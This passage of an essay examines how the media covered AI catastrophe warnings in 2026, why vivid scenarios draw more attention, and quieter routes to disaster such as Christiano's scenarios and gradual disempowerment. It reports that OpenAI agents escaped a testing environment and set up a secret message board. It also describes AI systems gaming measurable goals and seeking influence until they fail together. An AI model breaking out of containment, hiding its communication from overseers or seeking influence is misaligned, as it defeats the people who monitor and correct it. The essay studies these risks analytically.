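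Brian Phillips, who wrote the piece, wondered why Coxon, a little-known researcher, got more notice than years of similar warnings. He suggested that one reason was that AI systems had recently misbehaved in public. In July, for example, OpenAI agents had broken out of a testing environment and set up a secret message board. People who had read about that had a real event to think of, though it was far from a catastrophe. Coxon had also left before his shares in the company vested, which made his sincerity harder to doubt. We can't tell from the coverage how much each factor mattered, but it shows that a warning can spread widely without a scenario.

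News outlets soon published specific scenarios. On September 17, Scripps News published *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). The same day, Phillips published a humorous piece that pitted possible apocalypses against each other in a mock sports tournament. Serious rankings also direct attention to the winner, which is a weakness because the other scenarios can be more likely in total. For example, suppose one scenario has a 3% chance, 15 others have a 1% chance each, and no two can happen together. The total chance is 18%, and the 15 lower-ranked scenarios account for 15 percentage points of it.

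Phillips also complained about the numbers in the coverage. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The media quoted this as if it were a scientific result, but Phillips thought Hubinger had made it up on the spot. A number given without reasoning can mislead people as much as a story can, and it gives them fewer claims to dispute.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard noted that tech executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make readers less worried about present harms, but this doesn't quite answer Lennard, who objects to what powerful people choose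 to talk about. Still, years of warnings about extinction evidently hadn't prevented the opposition from growing. Lennard's complaint also isn't really about vivid stories, since one of the examples is the 2023 statement on extinction, a single sentence signed by hundreds of researchers and executives.

### Catastrophes without a dramatic moment

In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways an AI catastrophe could happen other than the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. He wrote that a catastrophe probably won't look like that stereotype.

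In the first scenario, AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and making people feel well informed is easier than informing them. As AI systems run more of society, the measurements keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to notice or change what is happening. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence because influence helped them do well. They behave usefully until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, causes many of them to fail at once, and by then people depend on them too much to recover.

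*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system schemes against them. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can do all of that work, this reason disappears, and ordinary people may lose their influence bit by bit.

These scenarios are much less fun to read than the race ending of *AI 2027*, so good-story bias predicts that people will underrate them. The reception of *AI 2027* is a small example of how readers can apparently pick the dramatic part out of a story whose decisive events are fairly dull. *AI 2027* says humanity's chance was gone by the end of 2027, after a committee vote and a few months in which officials came to rely on a helpful assistant. The next two years bring cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and nobody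 dies until 2030. Yet Wennerberg quotes the deaths, and *Inc.* put the end of humanity in its headline.

Specialists seem less prone to giving vivid scenarios more weight. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Both of Christiano's scenarios were on the list, and no scenario was a clear favorite. This suggests that people who have studied the dull scenarios take them about as seriously as the exciting ones, though it doesn't prove the researchers were right. I don't know of a comparable survey of the public.

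There are also good reasons to give gradual scenarios a lower probability. A slow decline leaves more time to notice and fix the problem, and some people would not call it a catastrophe if everyone stayed rich and healthy. To separate these reasons from good-story bias, researchers could describe the same gradual loss of control both as a dry summary and as a family's story over 20 years, and see whether people find the story version more likely.

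Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That timetable could fit a scenario in which influence-seeking systems fail together, but not one in which society spends decades improving the wrong measurements.
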